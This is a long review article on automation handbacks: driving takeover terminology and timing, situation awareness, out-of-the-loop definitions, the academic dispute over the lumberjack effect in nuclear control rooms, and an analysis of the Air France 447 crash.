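# When automation hands control back to people: takeover, readiness and the design of handbacks

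## Kinds of control transition and what it means to be out of the loop

Automated systems do a lot of work that people once did from moment to moment. Autopilots fly most of an airliner's cruise, control computers run chemical plants, some cars steer themselves on motorways, and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for someone) write software and answer customers. Nearly all of these systems have limits, and a person has to take over when conditions go beyond what the designers provided for or a component fails. A control transition is any change in who, person or machine, carries out a task or part of it. A handback is a control transition from automation to a person.

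Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads. About 280 metres ahead, cones close the lane for roadworks, and the car's software cannot handle closed lanes. A chime and a dashboard message tell the driver to take the wheel. This signal is a takeover request, which United Nations vehicle rules call a transition demand. The time budget is the ten seconds before the car reaches the cones. If the driver starts to steer after three seconds, the takeover time is three seconds. Takeover quality is how well the driver controls the car from then on, for instance whether the lane change is smooth and leaves room for a van alongside. Readiness is the driver's ability, when the chime sounds, to resume control safely within the ten seconds. A driver who has fallen asleep is not ready, and if nobody takes the wheel, the car may carry out a minimal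 risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a controlled stop.

The car in the example is at Level 3 on the driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the driver need not watch the road but must resume driving when the system signals, which makes the driver the fallback user. At Level 4, the system needs no human fallback within its operating conditions.

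### Who starts the change and who ends up in control

Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, classify driving by what the driver and car are doing at a given moment, whereas the SAE levels set out what the driver should be doing. They divide driving into steering, speed control and monitoring, and they rate the driver's monitoring with a value, alpha, from 0 (asleep at the wheel) to 1 (fully aware of the situation). State 1 is manual driving. In State 2 the car controls either steering or speed. In States 3, 4 and 5 it controls both, and the driver monitors all the time in State 3, some of the time in State 4 and not at all in State 5. A control transition reallocates steering or speed control between driver and car, while a monitoring transition changes only alpha.

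The distinction matters because a monitoring transition can happen without any change in the controls. A driver using a Level 2 system who picks up a phone moves from State 3 to State 4. The car behaves exactly as before, but any handback in the next minute becomes harder.

Lu and colleagues sort control transitions by who starts them, who has control afterwards, and whether they are optional or mandatory. This gives six types rather than eight, because automation follows rules in its software and so never starts an optional transition. Three of the six are handbacks. A driver may choose to switch off cruise control on an empty road, or may have to take over after noticing that the automation has failed. The automation may also start the handback, as it does at the roadworks and in traffic-jam assistants that switch off once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds,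 depending on the manufacturer. In the other three types, control goes to the automation, as in automatic emergency braking.

Lu and colleagues use this scheme to argue that whoever starts a transition is usually prepared for it, so transitions are risky when one party starts them and the other ends up in control. The roadworks example is a transition of this kind, since the car's software starts it and the driver, who is reading, ends up in control. Lu and colleagues also take up Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that taking over is a main task that automation leaves to its supervisor.

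Silent failure, in which automation fails without warning the person responsible, fits the framework much less well. Lu and colleagues class it as a mandatory transition that the driver starts, because the driver has to diagnose the fault. By their reasoning, that makes it one of the safer types, but the reasoning only covers drivers who notice the failure. The framework classifies completed transitions and leaves out moments when neither driver nor machine is in control, so it doesn't include a driver who never notices the failure and hits a barrier. This omission is defensible for sorting simulator studies but is a serious gap for understanding accidents.

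*When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) offers a vocabulary better suited to handbacks that go wrong. The agent who requests a transition is the initiator, and the agent who gets the request is the receiver. The definition doesn't require the receiver to comply. A driver can ignore the chime, and the car then has to fall back on its minimal risk manoeuvre. In a silent failure, the problem is that a person needs to act but has received no request.

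### Expectation, urgency and how much passes

Knowing who started a handback tells us little about whether it was foreseen. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener divide transitions to the driver into scheduled, imminent and driver-initiated. Their example of a scheduled transition is the motorway exit, where a system that drives only on motorways must return control on every trip. Its software can prepare for this from the moment the driver sets a destination. They criticise researchers for neglecting such cases in favour of imminent ones. The same roadworks can lead to either a scheduled or an imminent transition. The car can warn its driver minutes ahead if map data list the closure, but not if the first sign of it is a row of cones in the camera image.

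An unscheduled handback is not always an emergency. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* separates scheduled, emergency and non-emergency handovers, and for each it considers how far the driver and the system are responsible at the first alert, during the handover and on the return to automated control. The study drew on interviews with insurers and reports gaps between legal liability for an accident and the awareness the driver needs in the situation. Researchers who run experiments usually define urgency by the time available. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses a scheme in which a time budget of 8 seconds or less before a collision is high urgency, 8 to 15 seconds is medium, and 15 seconds or more is low. By that standard the ten seconds at the roadworks are of medium urgency,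 though they may feel more urgent to a driver who has been reading.

The last dimension is whether the person gets the whole task or part of it. The SAE levels describe functions as passing from one side to the other. Lu and colleagues point out that this leaves no place for shared control, where driver and machine both act on the steering wheel and the weight of each can vary. A task can also be divided more coarsely. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes driving as three nested control loops. The innermost keeps the car in its lane and at its speed, over milliseconds to seconds. The middle one handles manoeuvres such as lane changes, over seconds to minutes, and the outermost handles the route. A machine can keep the innermost loop and hand over a decision from the middle one, as in remote assistance, where a distant person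 answers a query from a driverless car or suggests a path while the car continues to steer and brake.

Five examples show how widely handbacks can differ on these dimensions. The last is an escalation, in which an AI agent or chatbot passes a task, decision or conversation to a person partway through.

| Handback | Who starts it | Expected? | Time available | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
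| An autopilot disconnects after a sensor fault | Automation, with an alarm | No | Almost none before control passes | Manual flying, all at once |
| A Level 3 car reaches roadworks | Automation, with a takeover request | Only if map data show the closure | Seconds, or minutes with early warning | All of the driving |
| Driving automation fails silently | The person, if the person notices | No | Unknown, possibly none | Steering, speed or both |
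| A driverless car puts a question to a remote assistant | Automation | Not at that moment | As long as the car can safely wait | One decision about what to do or where to go |
| An AI agent escalates a task | Automation, under its rules or by its own assessment | Yes, if the workflow has a fixed approval step | Often minutes or hours | A decision, or the rest of the task |

A car at motorway speed or an aircraft in flight cannot pause while a person catches up, but a driverless car can often stop, and an agent can often leave a file as it is. Pausing removes one kind of danger but adds others, since a stopped car may block a street and a newcomer may find a half-finished task hard to understand. In every row, the person has to work out what is going on before they can act well.

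### Situation awareness

Psychologists call the result of that process "situation awareness". The standard definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, and slides from her firm, SA Technologies, divide it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation, Level 2 is understanding what they mean, and Level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future. (These are separate from the SAE levels of driving automation.) At the roadworks, a driver at Level 1 sees cones and a van. At Level 2, the driver understands that the lane is ending and that the van occupies the only way out. At Level 3, the driver anticipates that the van will still be in the gap when the car reaches the cones, and brakes.

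The same slides cite a review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, in which failures of situation awareness were a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents that involved human error. That figure deserves some caution, because an investigator who knows how a flight ended will nearly always find something the crew missed, and the category is broad enough to include most mistakes. The figure is better evidence that situation awareness matters in general than that a failure of awareness explains any particular crash.

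Awareness can be tested level by level. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed simulated videos of an automated car to 340 American drivers recruited online. They used a method of Endsley's in which the experimenter freezes the scene and asks questions. In their training scene, the perception question asked which road user had been in front of the car (a pedestrian). The comprehension question asked what in the situation called for the participant's attention (the pedestrian meant to cross the street). The projection question asked what would need attention or intervention if the scene resumed (the car might hit the pedestrian). Six scenes with three questions each gave a maximum score of 18. Participants could not steer the car, so the scores don't measure whether they could have acted on what they knew. Still,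 the method shows why a glance at the road is weak evidence of readiness, since someone can answer the perception question correctly without knowing what will happen next.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and psychologists say that a person who has lost track of what is happening is "out of the loop". Merat and colleagues, a working group of academics, officials and car-industry researchers from Europe, North America and Japan, found an early use of the phrase in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, in which a computer could direct the planes and leave the human controller out of the loop. They also found that even members of their own group disagreed about what the loop was. Some authors used the phrase for drivers whose hands and feet were off the controls, and others for drivers who were no longer paying attention to the road.

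Their definition uses both. A driver who physically controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on the loop. Anyone who does not monitor is out of the loop, even someone steering by hand while thinking about something else. Monitoring requires understanding how the situation, including the automation's behaviour, is likely to develop, not just looking. The group treats the three conditions as ranges on a continuum, much as Lu and colleagues let alpha take any value between 0 and 1. The two schemes correspond fairly well, with State 3 on the loop, State 5 out of it, and State 4 somewhere between.

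Being out of the loop is harder to measure than to define. Merat and colleagues sensibly want to keep the condition separate from its effects on driving, but they also write that researchers can assume a driver was out of the loop if that driver responds worse to an impending collision than in manual driving. Taken alone, that test is circular, because being out of the loop can't explain slow responses if slow responses are how researchers identify it. They partly fix this by asking for a separate check on monitoring, mostly through eye-tracking, but eye-tracking is a much better measure of where a driver looked than of what the driver understood.

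Under this definition, Level 3 designers deliberately take the driver out of the loop, because buyers are paying not to have to watch the road, but then rely on the same driver to come back in. Merat and colleagues leave open whether drivers can return safely in one step or need a period on the loop first.

More recently, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argued in *Humanwashing* that the loop metaphor itself confuses two different things. Someone whom a colleague keeps in the loop receives information and normally does nothing with it. In a control loop, readings come in from sensors, instructions go out to motors, and the effects return in the next readings. Wilson and colleagues hold that most AI decision systems have no such return path, so calling them "human in the loop" makes them seem safe without specifying what the human can see or change.

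The objection is weaker for driving, which does have a control loop, and where Merat and colleagues already separate information from physical control. Their driver on the loop has information without physical control. The objection is stronger for AI agents, although these are a mixed case. An agent that runs code, reads the error message and tries again is closer to a robot with sensors than to a program that scores loan applications. Wilson and colleagues are right that what matters for the person supervising such an agent is how much the supervisor can see, when the supervisor can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect.

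### The timeline of a takeover

A takeover on request follows a regular sequence. The request sounds, the driver looks back at the road and puts their hands back on the wheel (in either order or together), the driver makes a first deliberate input, and some time later the car is under stable control. Researchers have named almost every interval in this sequence. The table uses the terms that Maggi and colleagues set out from the international standard ISO 21959, and adds the time to first glance, the time to hands on the wheel and the stabilisation time from other work.

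| Measure | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Takeover request | Automation reaches its limit, or the car reaches the hazard |
| Time to first glance | Takeover request | Eyes on the road |
| Time to hands on the wheel | Takeover request | Hands touch the wheel |
| Takeover time | Takeover request | First deliberate steering or braking |
| Intervention time | First deliberate input | End of the manoeuvre that deals with the situation |
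| Remaining action time | End of that manoeuvre | End of the time budget |
| Control stabilisation time | Automation switches off | Steady manual driving |

Driving recovery time is takeover time plus intervention time. Remaining action time is the time budget minus driving recovery time. If the driver at the roadworks begins to steer after three seconds and needs four more to change lanes, recovery takes seven seconds, which leaves three of the ten in the time budget. If the driver took seven seconds to begin steering, the same lane change would end one second too late.

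Published takeover times do not always cover the same interval. Liang and colleagues note that the ISO definition of takeover time ends at "the start of manual driving", which some researchers read as hands on the wheel and others as the first conscious input. They use the first conscious input, partly because the time people take to put their hands back on the wheel varies little between situations and seems to be largely reflex. Researchers usually count a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel as a conscious input, though Wintersberger and colleagues suggest 5% for the pedal. These thresholds detect only movement, so a startled jerk of the wheel would count as a conscious input just as a considered lane change would.

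Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Maggi and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the confusion to 73 of them. In an influential 2013 paper, Christian Gold and co-workers used "take-over time" for the amount of warning the driver was given, which is now called the time budget. Wintersberger and colleagues use "handback" for a transfer from driver to car, the reverse of its meaning in the roadworks example, and call the transfer to the driver a "handover". Maggi and colleagues would reserve "take-over" for what the receiving side does and "handover" for what the releasing side does, treating them as parallel processes. They say the distinction matters in practice because a driver begins to take over on looking up, but many systems begin to release control only when the wheel or pedal moves past a threshold, so the handover starts later than the take-over.

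The end of the takeover sequence is the least settled part. Wintersberger and colleagues distinguish sufficient control, when the driver is physically able to drive, from full control, when the driver's awareness is also complete. To identify full control, they propose checking that the driver glances at the road, then a side mirror, then another mirror, and that steering and speed are steady. They left the end point for steadiness undecided. In 2022, Maggi and colleagues still listed how to measure stable control as an open question. A study can therefore report takeover time to a hundredth of a second even though researchers have no agreed way to determine when the takeover ended.

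## Experiments on operators when automation fails

Long before self-driving cars, operators in chemical plants and power stations watched automatic control systems and took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly rare and difficult, and the automation has taken away the routine work that used to prepare operators for them.

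Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, first considered how manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Someone who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a novice (the crash of Air France 447 raised the same worry about airline pilots). When the output swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was wrong. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack that experience.

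Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so telling operators to monitor more carefully won't ensure that they notice a failure. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

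Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for part of each shift or, if that wasn't possible, train on a simulator. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

The argument so far rests on earlier studies and industrial experience. It does not establish how much skill, knowledge and awareness of the situation operators lose, or whether they lose more as automation does more. Skill and knowledge fade over months or years, but a person can lose track of the current situation in minutes. Nearly all the experiments below last no more than an afternoon, so they can detect only the faster loss.

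### The lumberjack effect

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the short-term loss in 1995. Their participants solved car-navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The experiment compared five levels of automation: the participant worked by hand, or the system recommended a choice, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant objected, or decided alone. When the expert system failed, participants took longer to decide after full automation than after manual work, and the intermediate levels did less harm. Automation reduced participants' understanding of the situation but not their perception of it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people who passively receive decisions understand less than people who make them.

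To see whether the pattern held more widely, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two co-workers pooled 18 experiments in 2014. To rank systems as different as air traffic control aids and simulated process plants, they used a scheme with four stages. In a hospital, automation might draw attention to abnormal symptoms (acquiring information), combine them into a diagnosis (analysing it), recommend a treatment (selecting an action) and run the infusion pump (carrying it out). A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of the work within a stage or reached later stages. The ranks give only an order, so rank 2 does not mean twice as automated as rank 1.

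Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch's team also converted the results to ranks. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank; otherwise they tied. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1, for each experiment and averaged the values.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | How the experiments divided |
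|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no relation, 1 very slightly better |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no relation, 2 better |

More automation improved routine performance and made the work feel somewhat easier, but people did worse when they had to resume the task by hand. Wickens and co-workers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the harder they fall. The evidence for the decline in manual performance is clearly weaker than the evidence for the benefits, with barely half of the relevant experiments showing a decline.

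Performance after a failure fell most sharply when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Across the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau for this measure was −0.90. Onnasch's team explained the drop by the generation effect, the finding that people remember better what they have produced themselves. An operator who still chooses each action stays familiar with the situation, even if a computer has done the analysis. The team therefore advised designers who worry about failures to leave people some part in selecting and carrying out actions. They also rejected the rule that a medium degree of automation is best, since each increase seemed to add some risk.

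That −0.90 is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Their taus were −0.82 and −1, and the same three Berlin researchers ran both. The boundary is plausible and has a good explanation, but two closely related studies can't establish it for cockpits and control rooms.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, doubted that the effect applied to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One tested air traffic controllers, another tested airline pilots, and two tested military personnel, in one case on a task outside their expertise. None of the four found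 a significant loss of situation awareness or performance after a failure, though not all of them measured both.

Endsley later replied that these null results came mostly from tiny samples. One of the military studies had six participants and the other had three in each condition. In the study of 20 controllers, performance with an unreliable aid was worse than manual performance, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). This is a fair objection to treating "no significant difference" as "no difference", and it applies equally to the 2014 meta-analysis, which scored such results as ties.

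Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. Their data came from a 2002 experiment on computerised operating procedures, run for another purpose. Eight crews of three worked with the procedures in manual form and at three degrees of automation.

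Each scenario began with a test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. Crews opened and closed 16 pilot valves, one of which failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not go on to its next step, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. The stuck valve became a problem again after a further disturbance, and then again after an automatic reactor shutdown. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to limit the loss of coolant. The valve that failed and the disturbance that followed varied between scenarios.

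Degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But crews reported poorer cooperation with the automation and more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, and both effects were statistically clear (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, slides on the Halden work).

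The slides describe three other simulator studies, which give the sceptical case limited support. In one on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did no measurable harm when something failed. But the participants worked alone, and the slides describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. Researchers searched the records for signs that people had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses had not occurred. But all the crews had highly automated plants, so the study could not show whether they would have done better with less automation.

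The oldest of the three, from 1998, raises a more basic problem, which is that "more automated" may have no single meaning for a whole plant. Specialists had ranked six scenarios by how automated they were, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to recover that ranking from counts and durations of automatic activity. Depending on the formula, they could produce almost any order. A plant has many controllers, interlocks and protection systems, all acting at different times. Several airlines had similar trouble with rigid levels of automation and went back to letting pilots combine autopilot functions as the situation required. This doesn't undermine laboratory results, where an experimenter switches one function on or off, but it limits how far a designer can apply them to a whole plant.

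### Did the nuclear study test the effect?

Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied to the 2020 paper with Angelina Sebok. Their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), welcomed the use of real operators but raised five objections. In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning addressed all five and withdrew nothing. Endsley entered the debate on Wickens's side in 2024, and Skraaning and Jamieson replied at length that year.

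One correct objection is that the nuclear study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether a gain in normal operation came with a loss after failure. It could still test for the loss, which is the part of the trade-off that matters for handbacks.

Wickens and colleagues doubted that eight crews were enough to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning replied by adding data from two more scenarios, and the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. A smaller effect could still go undetected, but the reanalysis makes it hard to argue that the original experiment missed a large one.

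Running each crew through more scenarios doesn't provide more observations of surprised crews. Every crew met a stuck relief valve in every scenario, and Endsley argued that they would have expected trouble after the first one. Skraaning and Jamieson said that the right response was far from obvious and that crews varied widely in whether and when they found it. But a crew can struggle with a fault it expects, and the lumberjack effect concerns people who are unprepared for a failure. Each crew could be surprised only once. With eight crews spread over four conditions, the experiment has about two such surprises per condition, which is far too few to settle anything.

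The finding that awareness improved is the weakest part of the case against the lumberjack effect. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Ratings made after the scenario also can't show what the operator understood when the fault occurred. Skraaning and Jamieson defended the questionnaire as a practical successor to an eye-tracking measure that had correlated with an established awareness test in two studies, but that correlation supports only the eye-tracking measure.

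They had a better point about double standards. The 2014 meta-analysis counted some operator errors, such as following bad advice, as signs of lost situation awareness, so lost awareness can't also explain those errors. Neither side has good evidence on what professional operators knew at the moment of failure.

Wickens and colleagues also thought the crews' complaints deserved more weight, since the crews had been asked directly about being out of the loop. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that unfamiliar technology or a dislike of automation could produce the same ratings. They may be right, but a designer would still want to know why trained crews found the more automated versions harder to work with. The ratings are a reason for concern about those versions, but they don't show that performance fell.

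Endsley added that the effect is probabilistic. Clear displays can reduce it, competing tasks can make it worse, and working through a checklist may be less prone to it than continuous control. If so, a single null result is only weak evidence against it. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the model, as its supporters present it, predicts that more automation leads to worse performance when the automation fails, with no exceptions listed. Endsley is probably right about how people behave, but if the effect depends on displays, workload and type of task, a designer can't predict the danger from the degree of automation alone.

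Outside nuclear power, *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) compared three levels of automation in railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption to the trains, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. The study shows that more automation can help when trains are disrupted, but it does not show what happens when the automation itself fails.

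### What counts as a failure of automation

Wickens and colleagues also objected to what failed in the nuclear study, and this started a separate argument. A valve failed, while the procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, kept working as designed. They held that a proper test would have made the procedure system stop working or give wrong advice, because a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

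Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, replied that this definition is too narrow, citing three aviation events. In 2009 a faulty height reading led the autothrottle of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 to cut engine power during the approach to Amsterdam, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway. The autothrottle followed its logic correctly, but few people would say the automation had worked.

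Skraaning and Jamieson sorted failures into three groups. In an elementary failure, an automatic function breaks or loses power. In a systemic failure, such as the one at Amsterdam, bad inputs or conflicts between systems make the automation act wrongly, though each part may be doing what its designers intended. An interaction breakdown occurs when people can't follow what the automation is doing, for instance because it enters a mode they don't know about. The stuck valve was a legitimate test under this scheme because it stopped the procedure system from continuing.

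Endsley agreed with them on this point but not with their taxonomy as a whole, which Endsley thought mixed causes with effects and blamed operators too much. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted a still broader view, in which failures belong to whole systems of people and machines. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification. Few people still defend the narrow definition, which never fit accidents well.

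Failures still differ under the broader definition. A procedure system that halts because a valve has not closed gives the crew a strong hint about what is wrong, whereas one that presents the wrong step as correct gives them no hint. The nuclear study is therefore decent evidence about the first kind of failure but very little about the second. Endsley noted that nobody has yet shown how people's responses differ between the types in the taxonomy, and Skraaning and Jamieson have begun simulator experiments at Halden on systemic failures.

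Endsley also argued that the accident record already shows experts losing track of what is happening in complex settings. In a published list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, Endsley classed 58% as problems of awareness or of being out of the loop. This shows that expertise doesn't make people immune to these problems. It can't show that a higher degree of automation makes failures worse, because the list doesn't include flights on which less automated aircraft had similar faults.

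The lumberjack effect is reasonable to expect in fairly simple tasks that people learn in a few hours, and even Jamieson and Skraaning accept it there. It remains unproven for licensed crews, and the nuclear data give some reason to think that any effect is not large, at least when the fault is apparent. Designers have good reason to worry about operators who are out of the loop, but the evidence does not yet justify using the degree of automation to gauge how badly those operators will do.

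An experiment to settle the matter would put licensed crews in a full-scope simulator with a support system that either only analyses the situation or also selects the actions. Both versions would work well for a long period while the experimenters recorded routine performance. Each crew would then face one failure without warning. For some crews the support system would stop, and for others a false sensor reading would lead it to recommend the wrong action. The simulator would freeze at that moment, and the crew would answer questions about current values and what was likely to happen next before dealing with the fault.

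Such a study needs many more than eight crews. Because each crew can be surprised only once, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 26 crews in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations), and about 64 in each for a medium one (0.5). Several plants would probably have to pool their training sessions. If the crews whose system selected actions did better in routine work and worse after the failure, Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts would be hard to sustain. If those crews did no worse after the failure, and the study was large enough to rule out any difference that matters for safety, that would be strong evidence that the lumberjack effect does not apply to control rooms.

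Even then, the slower losses Bainbridge described would remain untested. Measuring them means following operators for years and comparing those who regularly run the plant by hand with those who almost never do.

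## Air France 447: an abrupt handback to trained pilots

The licensed crews in the nuclear experiment were in a simulator and had reason to expect trouble. On 1 June 2009, at night over the Atlantic, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost their autopilot, speed readings and much of their aircraft's stall protection within seconds. The Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

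Search teams took almost two years to find the flight recorders on the seabed. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight almost second by second from the recordings.

### From autopilot to stall

At about 02:02 UTC the captain left the cockpit to rest, as is normal on a long flight. The co-pilot flying from the right-hand seat was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The co-pilot monitoring from the left-hand seat was 37 and had 4,479 hours on the type.

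Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure the pressure of oncoming air so that computers can calculate airspeed. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and the automatic thrust control soon followed. The aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds. The flying pilot said he had the controls, moved his sidestick left to correct the roll, and also pulled it back. A stall warning sounded briefly twice. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

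At 02:10:16 the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speed readings. The nose rose to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing actual airspeed. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continued. By 02:10:36 the left-hand speed display was working again and showed 223 knots.

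The stall warning returned at 02:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep to produce enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the flying pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

When the captain returned to the cockpit at about 02:11:42, the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. None of the three pilots had identified the stall by the time the aircraft hit the water at 02:14:28, with its nose still 16 degrees up.

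### What the pilots had to do at once

The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The flying pilot was on the controls within seconds, so the handback was quick by the usual measure of takeover time, but the quality of the takeover was very poor.

Flying by hand at cruising altitude requires small, gentle inputs. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning. The flying pilot moved the stick nearly from stop to stop in roll while pulling the nose up. The BEA simulated the first part of the event without his inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. He therefore needed to make some roll corrections but almost none to hold altitude.

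The pilots also had to work out what had failed. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the remaining automatic guidance and set a known pitch and thrust, but neither pilot called for it. Several computers had detected the conflicting speeds, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds.

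The aircraft's response to the stick had also changed. In an A330, computers use rules called control laws to translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Once the speed readings conflicted, the computers switched to a version of alternate law that lacks this protection and makes the stick act more directly in roll. In alternate law, the pilot also doesn't have to pull harder to hold the nose up as speed drops, which is how a pilot in a conventional aircraft can feel a stall approaching. The monitoring pilot read out the change of law, but the flying pilot may not have realized what it meant.

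The two co-pilots also had to coordinate with each other. At first they divided the work sensibly, with one flying and the other diagnosing the fault. But the monitoring pilot could not easily see the flying pilot's stick movements, and the flying pilot never said what flight path he wanted. After asking for a descent, the monitoring pilot went back to diagnosing the fault. He switched the flying pilot's display to another speed source just as the original was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading. Later he took control without the flying pilot's agreement, and the flying pilot took it back almost immediately without saying so.

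The captain had not formally named a deputy, so the less experienced co-pilot had the role by default. The BEA questioned that choice, but it did not find any fault in the briefing that, if corrected, would have changed what followed.

The co-pilots were on the loop, monitoring without controlling, rather than out of the loop as Merat and colleagues define it. They had been discussing the weather, had changed course two minutes earlier, and showed no sign of drowsiness on the voice recording. Even so, monitoring had not prepared them well enough to take over. The captain was out of the loop, and had to make sense of a falling aircraft from instruments that disagreed and two colleagues who could not explain what had happened. A gradual transfer of control might have helped the co-pilots take over, but control returned to them all at once.

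### Startle and the unanswered stall warning

The BEA uses "startle effect" for both the shock of the sudden autopilot disconnection and the stress that disrupted the pilots' handling, thinking and teamwork. Psychologists often separate startle, a brief reflex to a sudden stimulus, from surprise, the longer struggle to make sense of unexpected events. The BEA's broader usage combines problems that may need different training.

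Startle plausibly explains the first sharp pull on the stick, but the BEA thought it less easily explained why the pilot kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, acted on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, or had too much to process. The recordings do not show why he kept pulling, because he never said what he intended.

A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003 shows that a violent first reaction need not end in a crash. After ice affected at least two probes, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded repeatedly, and they responded with strong nose-down inputs. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

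The Air France pilots' silence about the stall warning is harder to understand, because a synthetic voice was repeating "stall". The BEA gives several possible reasons. People under a heavy workload can fail to register an alarm, especially when it conflicts with what they see. The earlier, truncated warnings may have made this one seem false. Once the speed limits disappeared from the display, the pilots had no visual sign specific to a stall. The flying pilot may also have mistaken the shaking of a stalling wing for a sign of excessive speed, a confusion that pilots' training materials encouraged.

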